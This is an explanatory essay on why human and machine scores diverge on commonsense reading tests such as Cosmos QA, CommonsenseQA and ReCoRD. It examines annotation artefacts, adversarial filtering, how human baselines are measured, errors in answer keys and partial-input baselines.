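# What a large gap between human and machine scores on commonsense reading tests shows

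## The tests, the 25-point gap and two explanations of it

A commonsense reading test consists of short texts, each with a question that the text does not answer outright. To answer, the reader must combine the text with something nearly everyone knows, such as that adults usually dress themselves. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language, give these tests to programs and people and compare the scores. Common sense has no precise definition. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, treat it as broad everyday background knowledge about how objects behave, what people want and feel, and what usually follows from what.

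"Cosmos QA: Machine Reading Comprehension with Contextual Commonsense Reasoning" introduced one such test in 2019 and reported that the paper's best program answered 68.4% of the items correctly, while people answered 94.0%. The gap, meaning the human score minus the machine score on the same test, was 25.6 percentage points. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how to interpret such gaps.

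### One item, step by step

Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *COSMOS QA*, took their texts from personal blogs. In one of them the blogger describes how humbling it is to need another person's help every morning with clothes, shoes and hair. Every menial task now takes "unprecedented" effort. The blogger has come to appreciate someone called Dan even more, adds in passing "I'm not dying after all", and turns to a happy visit from friends. The question is why the writer might have needed someone to dress him every morning, and the reader chooses among four answers:

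- The writer dislikes putting effort into these tasks.
- The writer has a physical disability.
- The writer is bad at doing his own hair.
- None of the above.

Each item has a text to read, called the passage, and four possible answers, called the options. In this example, the disability is the right option, and the three wrong ones are called distractors. Someone who guesses at random gets one item in four right, so the chance score is 25%. With two options it would be 50%.

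The blogger never mentions a disability, but a human reader infers one in small steps. Someone who keeps a blog and has friends to stay is presumably not a small child, and adults normally dress themselves. If the effort is new, the tasks used to be easy. The remark about not dying suggests illness or injury. Laziness fits badly with feeling humbled, and clumsiness with hair does not explain the trouble with shoes.

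Two of the distractors reuse words from the passage ("effort", "hair"), while the right option uses new ones. Huang and colleagues had advised the item writers to do this, to make the test harder for programs. The question also hints at the answer. Most people, if asked why a grown man needs someone to dress him every morning, would use common sense and think of a disability without reading the blog post.

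Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *ReCoRD*, wrote down formally what a program has to do in a test like this. Given a passage $p$ and a set $C$ of possible consequences or details, a program $M$ with common sense picks

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} P(c \mid p, M)$$

which is the candidate that it rates most probable after reading the passage. In a multiple-choice test, $C$ is the list of options. The formula puts no condition on where the probabilities come from. A program might get them from a chain of inference like the one above, or from habits of phrasing that happen to go with right answers, and it would earn the same mark either way.

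### What Cosmos QA contains

Cosmos QA has 35,588 items on 21,886 passages of about 70 words each. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions and answer options. Huang and colleagues encouraged them to ask about the causes and effects of events, plausible facts about people and things, and what would have happened if something had gone differently. Three workers then checked each item. Huang and colleagues kept it if at least two of them picked the intended answer and all three found the passage, question and options satisfactory.

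The checkers also found 2,369 items that at least one of them thought could be answered without the passage or without common sense. Huang and colleagues kept these items but replaced each correct answer with "None of the above", which became the right option.

Huang and colleagues designed Cosmos QA to avoid questions about stated facts. In SQuAD, the best-known reading test of the time, the reader can copy the answer out of the passage. In Cosmos QA, more than 83% of the correct answers do not appear in the passage. Huang and colleagues also judged that 93.8% of a random sample of 500 answerable questions needed common sense. Causes and consequences of events made up 27.2% of the sample, facts about a situation 23.8%, motives 16.0%, reactions 13.2%, the order of events 12.4%, counterfactuals 4.4%, and other types, such as cultural norms, 12.6%. (These shares add up to more than 100%, so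 some questions must count under more than one type.) The 93.8% is a judgement about what a person would need in order to answer, and it does not show whether a program needs the same thing.

### The scores of 2019

The simplest program that Huang and colleagues tried, called a "sliding window", compares each option with successive stretches of the passage and picks the closest match. It scored 24.9%, about the same as guessing. This is unsurprising, because the test's writers were advised to put words from the passage into the wrong options.

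Four neural networks of an older type scored higher, from 44.4% to 48.2%. They use attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the parts of the passage relevant to the question or the answer option. None of them was built on a pretrained language model.

GPT and BERT did. These models, from OpenAI and Google, had already learned the patterns of English by predicting words in large amounts of ordinary text. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned them on Cosmos QA. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of the task, in this case up to 25,588 items with the right option marked. GPT reached 54.4% and BERT 67.1%. The authors' own model, which adds attention between passage, question and option on top of BERT, reached 68.4%. People scored 94.0%, by majority vote of three crowdworkers on 200 items. (A BERT that trained first on SWAG, a test of guessing what happens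 next, and then on Cosmos QA got 68.9%, but the authors measure their headroom from 68.4%.)

Most of the improvement came from pretraining. BERT scored 18.9 points higher than the best older network, and components designed for this task added another 1.3. The scores don't show whether pretraining helped by teaching the models facts about the world or by making them quicker to pick up regularities in the wording of the options.

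### Gaps on neighbouring tests

Other tests also showed large gaps between human and machine scores. For *COMMONSENSEQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write questions based on ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts and the relations between them. One question is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (at a waterfall). Each question has five options and no passage, so strictly speaking the test measures common sense but not reading. *MCScript*, by Ostermann, Modi and colleagues (2018), uses simple stories about activities such as planting a tree, with two options per question. In ReCoRD, by Zhang and colleagues, the reader gets a news passage and a sentence with a missing name, and must find the name in the passage. The ReCoRD figures below count exact matches.

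| Test | Reported by | Chance score | Machine score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Huang and colleagues | 25 | 68.4 | 94.0 | 25.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Talmor and colleagues | 20 | 55.9 | 88.9 | 33.0 |
| MCScript | Ostermann and colleagues | 50 | 72.0 | 98.2 | 26.2 |
| ReCoRD | Zhang and colleagues | 18.6 | 45.4 | 91.3 | 45.9 |

The gaps are hard to compare across tests. Cosmos QA and MCScript have almost the same gap, but random guessing scores 50% on MCScript. The best program got 63% of the way from the chance score to the human score on Cosmos QA and 46% on MCScript. This does not make MCScript the harder test, because its best program was an attention network from before BERT, and a network of the same design got only 28% of the way on Cosmos QA. Much of the difference between any two rows of the table may come from which models existed when the researchers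 ran the test.

MCScript also produced a result that makes it harder to read its gap as missing common sense. Ostermann and colleagues had marked which questions a reader can answer from the story and which need everyday knowledge (27.4% of the total). Their best program scored 70.9% on the questions about the story and 75.2% on the commonsense ones. Their explanation is that many commonsense questions have the same answer whatever the story (showers take a few minutes), and that the program had apparently memorised these answers. For a successor test, *MCScript2.0*, Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019) changed how they collected questions and raised the commonsense share to half. They again found that the task was easy for people and that existing programs did badly on it.

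### Missing inference, or the make-up of the test

The makers of these tests mostly explained their gaps by missing inference. People find the items easy, but answering them requires conclusions that the passage does not state. The programs fell well short despite plenty of training examples, so they probably could not draw those conclusions. Huang and colleagues supported this explanation by reading 100 of their model's errors. In 33% of them, the model had picked an answer at odds with human common sense. For example, one passage is about a mother who relies on a daycare centre, and the question is what she would do if she could not find one. The model chose the option in which she leaves the baby alone at home. Another 19% of the errors were on questions that needed several commonsense steps in a row.

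That is about half of the errors. Another 30% involved piecing together a complicated passage, and in 14% the right option was "None of the above". By this sorting, the shortfall is only partly one of common sense in the narrow sense. The sorting describes what a person would have had to do to get the item right, so it doesn't explain why the model went wrong.

Some researchers still hold the missing-inference view about newer models. *BrainBench* (2026) presents 100 brainteasers that its authors consider trivially easy for people. As of March 2026, the best of eight frontier models answered 80.3% correctly. The authors think the models know enough about the world but fail because they rely on surface rules of thumb that work in most contexts but not on these questions.

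The other explanation starts from the fact that a score depends on both the model and the test. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a task, the skill one wants a model to show, from a benchmark, a particular dataset and scoring rule meant to measure that skill. In their example, Cosmos QA, the task is multiple-choice reading comprehension, and the benchmark is accuracy on one sample of questions about English personal narratives. They hold that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully.

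The choice of wrong answers affects how well a model scores. Talmor and colleagues normally use wrong answers that have the same relation to the question's topic as the right one, plus one that a worker makes up. When they kept the questions but replaced these wrong answers with random concepts from ConceptNet, BERT's score rose from 55.9% to 92.3%, above the 88.9% that people scored on the hard version.

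Some tests are also badly made. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) examines HellaSwag, a popular test that involves choosing how a scene continues, and reports ungrammatical text, typos, misleading prompts and options that were equally correct. By 2026 Gevers and Daelemans could take it for granted that commonsense tests have flaws, and they asked whether the scores still predict anything.

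The CommonsenseQA experiment does not establish, though, that the 33-point gap was an illusion. Talmor and colleagues rejected random distractors because surface clues make them easy to eliminate. On that view, the 92.3% is misleading and the 55.9% is closer to what BERT could do. The experiment shows that the score depends on how the test was made, but not whether the real difference between people and models was larger or smaller than the reported gap.

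### Which way artefacts push the score

An annotation artefact is a pattern, left by the way a dataset was written, that lets a model predict the right answer without the intended reasoning. A model takes a shortcut when it uses such a pattern instead of that reasoning.

The term comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They studied datasets in which crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that could not be. Workers in a hurry fell into habits, such as writing false sentences by using "nobody" or "no", or by saying that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. In SNLI, one of these datasets, a simple text classifier put 67.0% of the written sentences into the right category without receiving the original sentences.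 Always choosing the most common category would have been right 34.3% of the time.

Cues like these raise machine scores. In a test with a human-machine gap they make the gap smaller than the difference in reasoning behind it. A crude calculation gives a feeling for the size of this. Suppose a model answers a share $r$ of the items by the intended inference, and on the rest has a hit rate of $g$. Its score is then

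$$s = r + (1-r)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

The Cosmos QA score of 0.684 gives an $r$ of 0.58 if the items not answered by inference are guessed blindly ($g = 0.25$). If cues raise the hit rate on those items to 0.40, about what BERT scored on Cosmos QA when given only the answer options, $r$ drops to 0.47. People who scored 0.94 and otherwise guessed blindly would have an $r$ of 0.92. The reported gap of 25.6 points would then correspond to a difference in inference of 34 points without cues and 45 points with them. These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, because real items do not divide neatly into reasoned and guessed, but they show that a given score reflects less inference when the cues are better.

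Adversarial filtering, which uses a model to remove or replace the items or distractors it finds easy, can instead widen the gap between human and machine scores. To build ReCoRD, Zhang and colleagues generated 770,000 items automatically from news articles and ran a strong reading program, SAN, on all of them. They discarded the 68% that SAN answered correctly, which left 244,000. Crowdworkers answered only about half of these correctly, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the items that workers had answered correctly. Each item in the final test needed correct answers from two workers. SAN, retrained on the remaining items, scored 39.8%, and new human answers scored 91.3%. Some of that gap arose because every item had been chosen as one that SAN had failed and a person had solved.

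Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied this kind of filter to existing tests, including Cosmos QA. The stronger the model that did the filtering, the lower the scores of the models they then tested, although on Cosmos QA most stayed far above chance. Bowman and Dahl point out that any model that makes mistakes would fail a test made up only of questions it gets wrong. The best model of 2019 missed roughly 2,200 of the 7,000 Cosmos QA test items. On those items alone, the same model would score zero, and the gap would equal the human score on them.

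Zhang and colleagues used filtering to remove items that a program can solve by matching a paraphrase, and they seem to have succeeded, since only 3% of a sample of the remaining items were of that kind. But a filter also discards items that the model solved in the intended way, and Bowman and Dahl object that it can stop a test from measuring skills that the task requires and the model already has. The drop in score after filtering is hard to interpret because it partly corrects an overestimate of the model's ability and partly results from removing items the model solved properly.

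So "the gap is just an artefact" can mean two opposite things. Showing that a test's options give away the answers strengthens the case for missing inference, because the model needed those clues to score even as well as it did. The case is weaker if the test makers kept the items that models fail. A third flaw, items with two equally good options, lowers the scores of both people and programs.

Cosmos QA has features that could raise a model's score and others that could lower it. Crowdworkers wrote both its right and its wrong options, the kind of situation in which Gururangan and colleagues found their artefacts. Phang and colleagues chose it partly because nobody had used a model adversarially in making it, which is true of the items but not quite of the distractors. In 70% of the 33,219 items that passed the checks, Huang and colleagues used BERT to find the least challenging distractor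 and replaced it with "None of the above". Removing an easy distractor should lower a model's score. But "None of the above" is the right option in only about 9% of the items where it appears, so a model that learns to ignore it there can guess among three options instead of four, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to about 30%.

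## Where the human score comes from

The 94.0% human score on Cosmos QA comes from 200 items drawn at random from the 7,000 in the test set. Huang and colleagues had three crowdworkers answer each item, at ten cents per answer, or $60 in total. The majority vote matched the intended answer on 188 of the 200.

With only 200 items, the human score depends noticeably on which ones were drawn. A 95% confidence interval for 188 out of 200 runs from about 90% to 96.5%. The machine score is precise to within about one point because the model answered all 7,000 items. Given both margins of error, the true gap could be between about 21 and 28 points.

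The people and the model were therefore scored on different sets of items. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, call this the most glaring problem with the human scores in *SuperGLUE* (2019), a popular collection of language-understanding tests. For most of its tasks, people answered only 100 items, which in one case was 3% of the test set. The human sample in Cosmos QA is also just under 3%. If the items are drawn at random, the mismatch adds noise but no bias, and the interval above already includes that noise. An easy fix is to score the model on the same items as the people, as *EgoIntent* (2026), a test about people's actions and intentions, does with 320 samples.

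### One person or a vote of three

The 94.0% is the score of a panel, and a panel usually does better than its members. Suppose each worker is right with probability $p$, and that one worker's mistake on an item makes a mistake by the others no more likely. The vote is right if all three workers are right, or if exactly two of them are:

$$P(\text{vote right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.85$ this gives 0.939, so three people who each get 85% of the items right would produce the published human score. The formula counts a three-way split as a miss. The 68.4% is the score of one model answering alone. The gap between that model and one person who gets 85% right would be about 17 points.

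Huang and colleagues do not report how well individual workers did, so 85% is a guess based on treating workers' errors as independent. Some errors are independent, as when a worker skips a line or clicks the wrong button and the other two outvote him. But a misleading item misleads several people at once. In the extreme case, all three workers fall for the same distractor on the same 12 items and make no other mistakes. Voting then changes nothing, and each worker also scores 94%.

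A similar test, *SWAG*, suggests where between 85% and 94% a single worker's score on Cosmos QA might lie. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had five crowdworkers answer the same 100 four-option items about what happens next in a video. One worker scored 82.8%, a vote of three about 85%, and a vote of five 88%. If the workers' errors had been independent, the votes should have reached 92% and 96%. Pooling three people therefore added about two points instead of the expected nine. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 items, but they suggest that people's errors on this kind of test overlap heavily. If the same is true of Cosmos QA, one worker would score about 92%.

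| Human yardstick on Cosmos QA | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of three, as published | 94 | 26 |
| One worker, if voting adds as little as it did on SWAG | 92 | 23 |
| One worker, if errors are independent | 85 | 17 |
| One worker, if errors are independent and the true vote score is only 90 | 80 | 12 |

The last row combines two unfavourable assumptions, and the SWAG scores are evidence against one of them, that errors are independent. The row still leaves a gap of 12 points. The choice between a person and a panel can reduce the gap by a few points, perhaps as many as nine, but it cannot account for all of it.

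A vote is a good way to find out whether an item has an answer that people can agree on, because it removes the lapses of workers hurrying through ten-cent tasks, but it is a poor test of whether a program reads as well as a person. Researchers often report the vote without discussing the choice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for a brief justification whenever the human figure is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's. *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, reports a separate score for each of its five annotators (84.3% to 86.7% on 300 questions) along with their pooled average of 85.3%. Declerck and colleagues want test makers to publish every individual answer so that anyone can recompute the human score in another way.

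### Who answered, and under what conditions

The human score also depends on which humans took the test and how well they understood the task. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that was then the standard benchmark for models like BERT. For each task, they gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. The average human score was 87.1, against 80.5 for BERT. Nangia and Bowman call their figure a conservative estimate, and people with relevant training have scored higher on at least one task. When judging whether sentences are grammatical, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the answer key, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

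On another GLUE task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT beat the workers by nine points of accuracy. Nangia and Bowman could not work out concise instructions that matched the answer key. BERT could learn the key's conventions from 364,000 marked examples, while the workers had only 20. A human score can therefore be low because people don't know what the test makers want. This should matter less for Cosmos QA, where the instruction is simply to choose the most plausible answer.

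Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores. They report that the crowdworkers behind the human score on ReCoRD, the news-based test with the 46-point gap, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on six of the SuperGLUE tasks earned $23.75. On Cosmos QA, ten cents an item comes to $12 an hour at 30 seconds per item, or $6 an hour at a minute per item. If the workers rushed, careful readers would score above 94% and the gap would be wider than the published one.

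Test makers can also raise the human score by choosing who takes the test. For the tasks it measured itself, *SuperGLUE* admitted only workers who did at least as well as the median worker in training, and then took a vote of five. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead recommends testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Three anonymous crowdworkers per item fall well short of that, although nobody has shown that a representative sample would do better or worse on questions about everyday blogs.

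The best evidence on testing conditions comes from tests that ask questions about pictures. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers that introduced such tests. Of these, 52 reported no human score, and another 28 reported one without the number of participants. In the paper's own experiment, 153 people answered items from ten of these tests under four viewing conditions. Human accuracy on a single test varied by as much as 24 points between conditions. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked.

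An untimed reading test has no counterpart to an 80-millisecond glimpse, so we can infer little about Cosmos QA from the 24 points. A smaller effect from the same experiment is a closer parallel. Among people with unlimited viewing time, those who read the question before seeing the picture scored 5.2 points higher than those who got the question afterwards. Readers of a blog passage might also gain from knowing the question in advance, but the gain is probably small because anyone can reread a 70-word passage in seconds.

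### Screening the items before the measurement

Huang and colleagues measured the human score after their three-worker check had removed the items that people disagreed about. They also limited the test set to items from a group of workers who had excelled at writing questions and answers.

The measurement then repeated the main part of the check. Three workers again answered each item, and two correct answers were again enough. The 94% score is bound to be high, because it is the rate at which a second panel of three agreed with an answer that a first panel had already confirmed.

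An example with invented numbers shows how screening raises the human score. Suppose four fifths of the drafted items are clear, and each worker gets them right 95% of the time. The other fifth are unclear, and each worker gets them right half the time. A majority vote of three workers would be right on 89% of all the drafts. If only the items on which a first panel voted for the intended answer are kept, nearly all the clear items survive and half of the unclear ones drop out. A second panel of equally accurate workers then scores 94% on the remaining items.

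Huang and colleagues do not report how many drafts failed their check, so nobody can calculate the size of the effect for Cosmos QA. It can be large in other tests, such as SWAG, where the right answer is normally the caption that came next in the video. Crowdworkers who saw this ending among six candidates ranked it first or second only 73.7% of the time. Zellers and colleagues accepted it as a right answer only in those cases, so the test left out the cases where people failed to predict what happened.

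*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to measure how much this kind of selection raises the human score. The test consists of elementary text and picture tasks that leading AI models sometimes get wrong. Four people attempted each of 315 draft tasks, and individual accuracy was 80.3%. Kelly and colleagues then kept only the tasks that at least three of the four had solved. On the 251 remaining tasks, individual accuracy works out at 90.8%. A quality audit removed another 115 tasks for ambiguity and similar faults, but the figure stayed at 90.8%, so the whole ten-point rise came from the three-out-of-four rule. We should expect a smaller rise for Cosmos QA, because Huang and colleagues collected new answers to compute the score, whereas Kelly and colleagues reused the answers they had selected the tasks with.

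Screening is normal practice and seems justified. If people cannot agree on why the blogger did something, the item has no right answer, and marking a model wrong on it measures nothing. Without screening, the test would also contain crowdworkers' mistakes and nonsense. *Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022), a later test of a similar kind, also kept only questions on which a majority of three checkers chose the writer's answer. Three new people who had not done any checking then answered every question in the test set, giving a human score of 92.5%.

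The defence justifies the selection of items, but that selection also means the human score of 94% applies only to questions that people had already shown they could answer. It does not measure how often people correctly infer what a blog leaves unstated. Measuring that would require a way of establishing the right answers other than asking people.

Screening out unclear items presumably makes the test easier for the model too, but Nangia and Bowman's data suggest that humans benefit more. On the GLUE items where all five workers agreed, the human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5. The human gain was about twice BERT's, and the gap grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. Part of the increase comes from the method, since the same votes were used to pick the items and to calculate the human score.

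Some Cosmos QA items seem not to have been checked in their final form. In 8.4% of the test items, "None of the above" is the right option because Huang and colleagues deleted the original right answer after the checkers had approved the item, and they describe no second check. To answer such an item correctly, a reader has to reject all three remaining options, which crowdworkers wrote to be tempting. A random sample of 200 would contain about 17 of these items, and some of the panel's 12 misses may well be among them.

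### Disagreement and errors in the answer key

Even a screened item can have a debatable answer. In the daycare question, the intended answer is that the mother would try to find a babysitter. Huang and colleagues' model chose the option that she would leave her baby at home alone. Another option marked wrong is that she would take the baby to work. That would be hard for a nurse, but some parents do it, and nothing in the passage rules it out.

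Items like this limit every score. If the answer key differs from what sensible readers conclude on a share $e$ of the items, someone with perfect common sense scores $1 - e$. The key can also be plainly wrong. Declerck and colleagues found a SuperGLUE item whose passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but whose key gives "yes" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel.

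Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new human answers for each of 1,532 items from a commonsense test called αNLI. Each item gives the beginning and end of a very short story and two candidate explanations of how one led to the other. In one story, Sadie is on a huge hike, and at the end she pushes herself and reaches the peak. In the answer key, the better explanation is that she wanted to go to the top, but 58 of the 100 people preferred the other explanation, that she almost gave up midway. The new majority disagreed with the key on 10.6% of all the items.

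They then recruited a separate crowd, again 100 people per item, for a sample of 200 items. This crowd's majority vote scored 88.5% against the old key and 97% against a new key made from the first crowd's answers. RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 85.3% against the old key and 83.7% against the new one. The gap was about 3 points with the old key and 13 with the new one. The human score is the majority vote of 100 people, so the gap to a single person would be smaller. Still, the model had looked almost human under the old key, mostly because more of the crowd's answers were counted as wrong.

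The models' own errors were also concentrated on disputed items. Where people agreed most, the models were right about 90% of the time, and where people agreed least, most of them scored below 60% on a test where guessing gives 50%. (A filter that keeps the items models fail will therefore tend to keep disputed ones.)

Doubtful items can widen the gap or narrow it. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) took 125 items each from CommonsenseQA and from Social IQa, a test about social situations. People rated the plausibility of each answer option without seeing the others. In 22.4% of the items, the option with the highest average rating was not the one in the key. For example, one question is how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. The raters found "proud" most plausible,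 but the key has a different answer. Palta and colleagues inspected the doubtful items by hand and found that most were ambiguous or had options that did not fit the question.

New majority votes on the complete items matched the key in 89.1% of cases on Social IQa and 87.4% on CommonsenseQA, but in only about 71% and 70% on the doubtful items alone. Nine language models also scored lower on the doubtful items. On Social IQa their average fell from 84.1% on the sound items to 53.8% on the doubtful ones, a larger drop than in the human score. On CommonsenseQA it fell from 82.8% to 63.4%, a slightly smaller drop than in the human score. Removing the doubtful items would therefore shrink the average gap between human and model scores from about 12 points to 10 on Social IQa and widen it from about 9 to 10 on CommonsenseQA. Both changes are uncertain because there are only 28 doubtful items per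 test.

The ceiling for Cosmos QA is probably higher than on these tests, because at least two checkers had confirmed each original answer, whereas the αNLI key rested on a single judgement. The 12 human misses in 200 suggest that people reject the key roughly 6% of the time, though with sampling error the true rate could be as high as 10%. The model missed 31.6% of the test items, and faults in the key can account for only a small part of that. Measuring the gap from 94% rather than 100% already allows for them.

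This kind of ceiling matters more once models get close to it. Declerck and colleagues point out that a program can match a faulty answer key by learning accidental regularities shared by the training and test items, while people, who have no access to those regularities, answer what they think is true and are marked wrong. A program that outscores people on items with a wrong key is better at predicting which answers the test writers chose, but it may have no more common sense than people do.

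## Answering with part of the item missing

A model that scores 68.4% on Cosmos QA may not have needed all three parts of each item: the passage, the question and the options. If it could have picked many of the right options without the passage, then both its score and the gap between that score and the human 94.0% only partly measure reading. Researchers check this by removing part of every item and retraining the model.

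### The procedure and where it came from

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the partial-input test in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the item the model may see, for example only the options.
2. Delete everything else from the training items and the test items.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training items.
4. Score it on the reduced test items.

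Without the retraining in step 3, a model might fail on items that lack the passage merely because all its training items had one. Training on reduced items lets the model learn to use whatever is left. If it then scores well above chance, the remaining text must contain information about the right answer.

The test became common in 2018 through work on natural language inference, the task in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues gave an SNLI classifier only the second sentence of each pair. They then divided the test items into easy ones, which the classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three models they retrained on both sentences scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

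In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) took ten datasets of sentence pairs and withheld the first sentence of each pair from their model. On six of the datasets, the model still clearly beat always giving the most common answer. On one of those six, which asks, for example, whether someone in a sentence was aware of what was happening, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model that read both sentences scored 80.6%.

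Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied this method to reading comprehension. To avoid changing the models' design, they replaced text instead of deleting it. They removed the information in the questions by pairing each passage with a random question, and the information in the passages by filling them with gibberish and inserting the candidate answers at random places. In one of the tests they used, a model reads 20 sentences from a children's book and fills in a word missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 52.5% with the 20 sentences and 55.7% without them.

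SQuAD did much better. Models scored 79.1 with both the question and the passage, 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage, on a scale that measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. Without the passage, a SQuAD model has no text to choose an answer from, whereas a multiple-choice test always includes the right answer among its options. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019) found that scores on several multiple-choice tests stayed above chance even with both the passage and the question removed. Cosmos QA's makers accepted this weakness when they chose multiple choice over SQuAD's format.

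Kaushik and Lipton suspected that papers introducing datasets are more likely to be accepted if they leave out unflattering scores from models given only part of each item, but Huang and colleagues reported theirs.

### Cosmos QA with parts removed

Two later papers repeated the exercise with stronger successors of BERT. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) used ELECTRA-large. Ashida and Sugawara used DeBERTa-large to compare Cosmos QA with their own test. All scores are percentages of items answered correctly, and chance is 25%.

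| Model | Reported by | Complete item | No question | No passage | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Huang and colleagues | 67.1 | 64.5 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| ELECTRA-large | Liusie and colleagues | 84.5 | 79.0 | 68.5 | 57.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | Ashida and Sugawara | 87.8 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 57.2 |

(The BERT scores are for the 7,000 test items. The ELECTRA scores are for the roughly 3,000 development items, because the test answers are not public. This hardly matters, since BERT's scores on the two sets differ by one point at most.)

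Without the passage, seeing only the question and the options, BERT still answers 55.9% of the items correctly. That is 30.9 points above chance, or 73% of the 42.1 points it scores above chance with the passage. ELECTRA also keeps 73% of its above-chance accuracy and DeBERTa keeps 76%, although the three models differ considerably in strength.

Most of the improvement between 2019 and 2022 also appears when the passage is removed. From BERT to DeBERTa, the score on complete items rose by 20.7 points and the score without the passage rose by 16.6, so the advantage of having the passage grew only from 11.2 points to 15.3.

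These are high figures even for a multiple-choice test. The same DeBERTa kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy on RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese pupils, and 47% on QuAIL, another reading test. Measuring from chance matters when comparing tests. *LogiQA* (2020), which introduced a test of logical reasoning, reported that a model fell from 35.3% to 28.9% without the passage, and called this comparable to BERT's fall on Cosmos QA. But the LogiQA model lost 62% of the ten points it had above chance, whereas BERT lost 27% of its above-chance accuracy. This suggests that LogiQA depends more on its passages, even though BERT lost more raw points (11.2 against 6.4).

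The passage adds 11.2 points to BERT's score only when BERT already has the question. Adding the passage to the options alone raises the score by 24.2 points, and the question then adds only 2.6. If the question is added first, it adds 15.6 points and the passage adds 11.2. The passage and the question overlap because a Cosmos QA question often repeats the central fact of its passage, as the one about getting dressed does.

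The 11.2 points are also a net figure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper about models that judge other models' mistakes, treats the difference between two accuracies as the share of items gained minus the share lost, and the same arithmetic applies here. Huang and colleagues report only totals, so the passage may have corrected wrong answers on 11% of the items and spoiled no right ones, or corrected as many as 44% and spoiled 33%. The second case is far-fetched, but some answers must have changed in each direction.

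### Two tables that disagree about the question

Without the question, BERT loses 2.6 points and DeBERTa loses 28.4. That is a very large disagreement about the same test.

Huang and colleagues examined their own figure and concluded that Cosmos QA asks only a few general types of question, such as what happens next or what happened before. A model can therefore often guess the question from the passage and the options. In the daycare item, for example, they make the question fairly obvious.

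This explanation should also hold for DeBERTa, the better model. ELECTRA is nearly as strong as DeBERTa and lost only 5.5 points, which counts against the idea that newer models rely more on the question. Ashida and Sugawara's set-up doesn't seem to have a general fault, because their results for RACE look normal. On that test, DeBERTa scored 46.6% with the options alone and 69.8% with the options and the passage.

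When the question is missing, adding the passage raises DeBERTa's score from 57.2% to only 59.4%, a gain of 2.2 points, compared with 24.2 for BERT and 21.6 for ELECTRA. The 59.4% looks like an outlier given the other two results, and DeBERTa probably did not learn to use the passage. Training large models on a new task sometimes gets stuck like this, so a single bad run could explain the score, but this is a guess that would need a repeat run to confirm.

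If so, Cosmos QA mostly tests whether a reader can pick the statement, out of four, that best fits a passage, and the question adds little. Choosing the most plausible statement given a text is still a reasonable definition of commonsense reading, and the formula from the ReCoRD paper doesn't include a question either.

### How much inference fits into a score of 67.1%

The partial scores can now supply the hit rate $g$ in the earlier formula $r = (s-g)/(1-g)$, because a partial-input model has no access to the intended inference. Suppose that cues settle a share $c$ of the items not solved by inference, and that the model guesses the others among four options. Then $1-g = (1-c)(0.75)$, and the formula becomes

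$$1 - s = (1-r)(1-c)(0.75).$$

The result depends heavily on which partial-input model supplies $g$.

| What counts as a cue | $c$ for BERT | $r$ for BERT | $r$ for DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 56% | 84% |
| Whatever a model can get from the options alone | 20% | 45% | 71% |
| Whatever a model can get without the passage | 41% | 25% | 56% |

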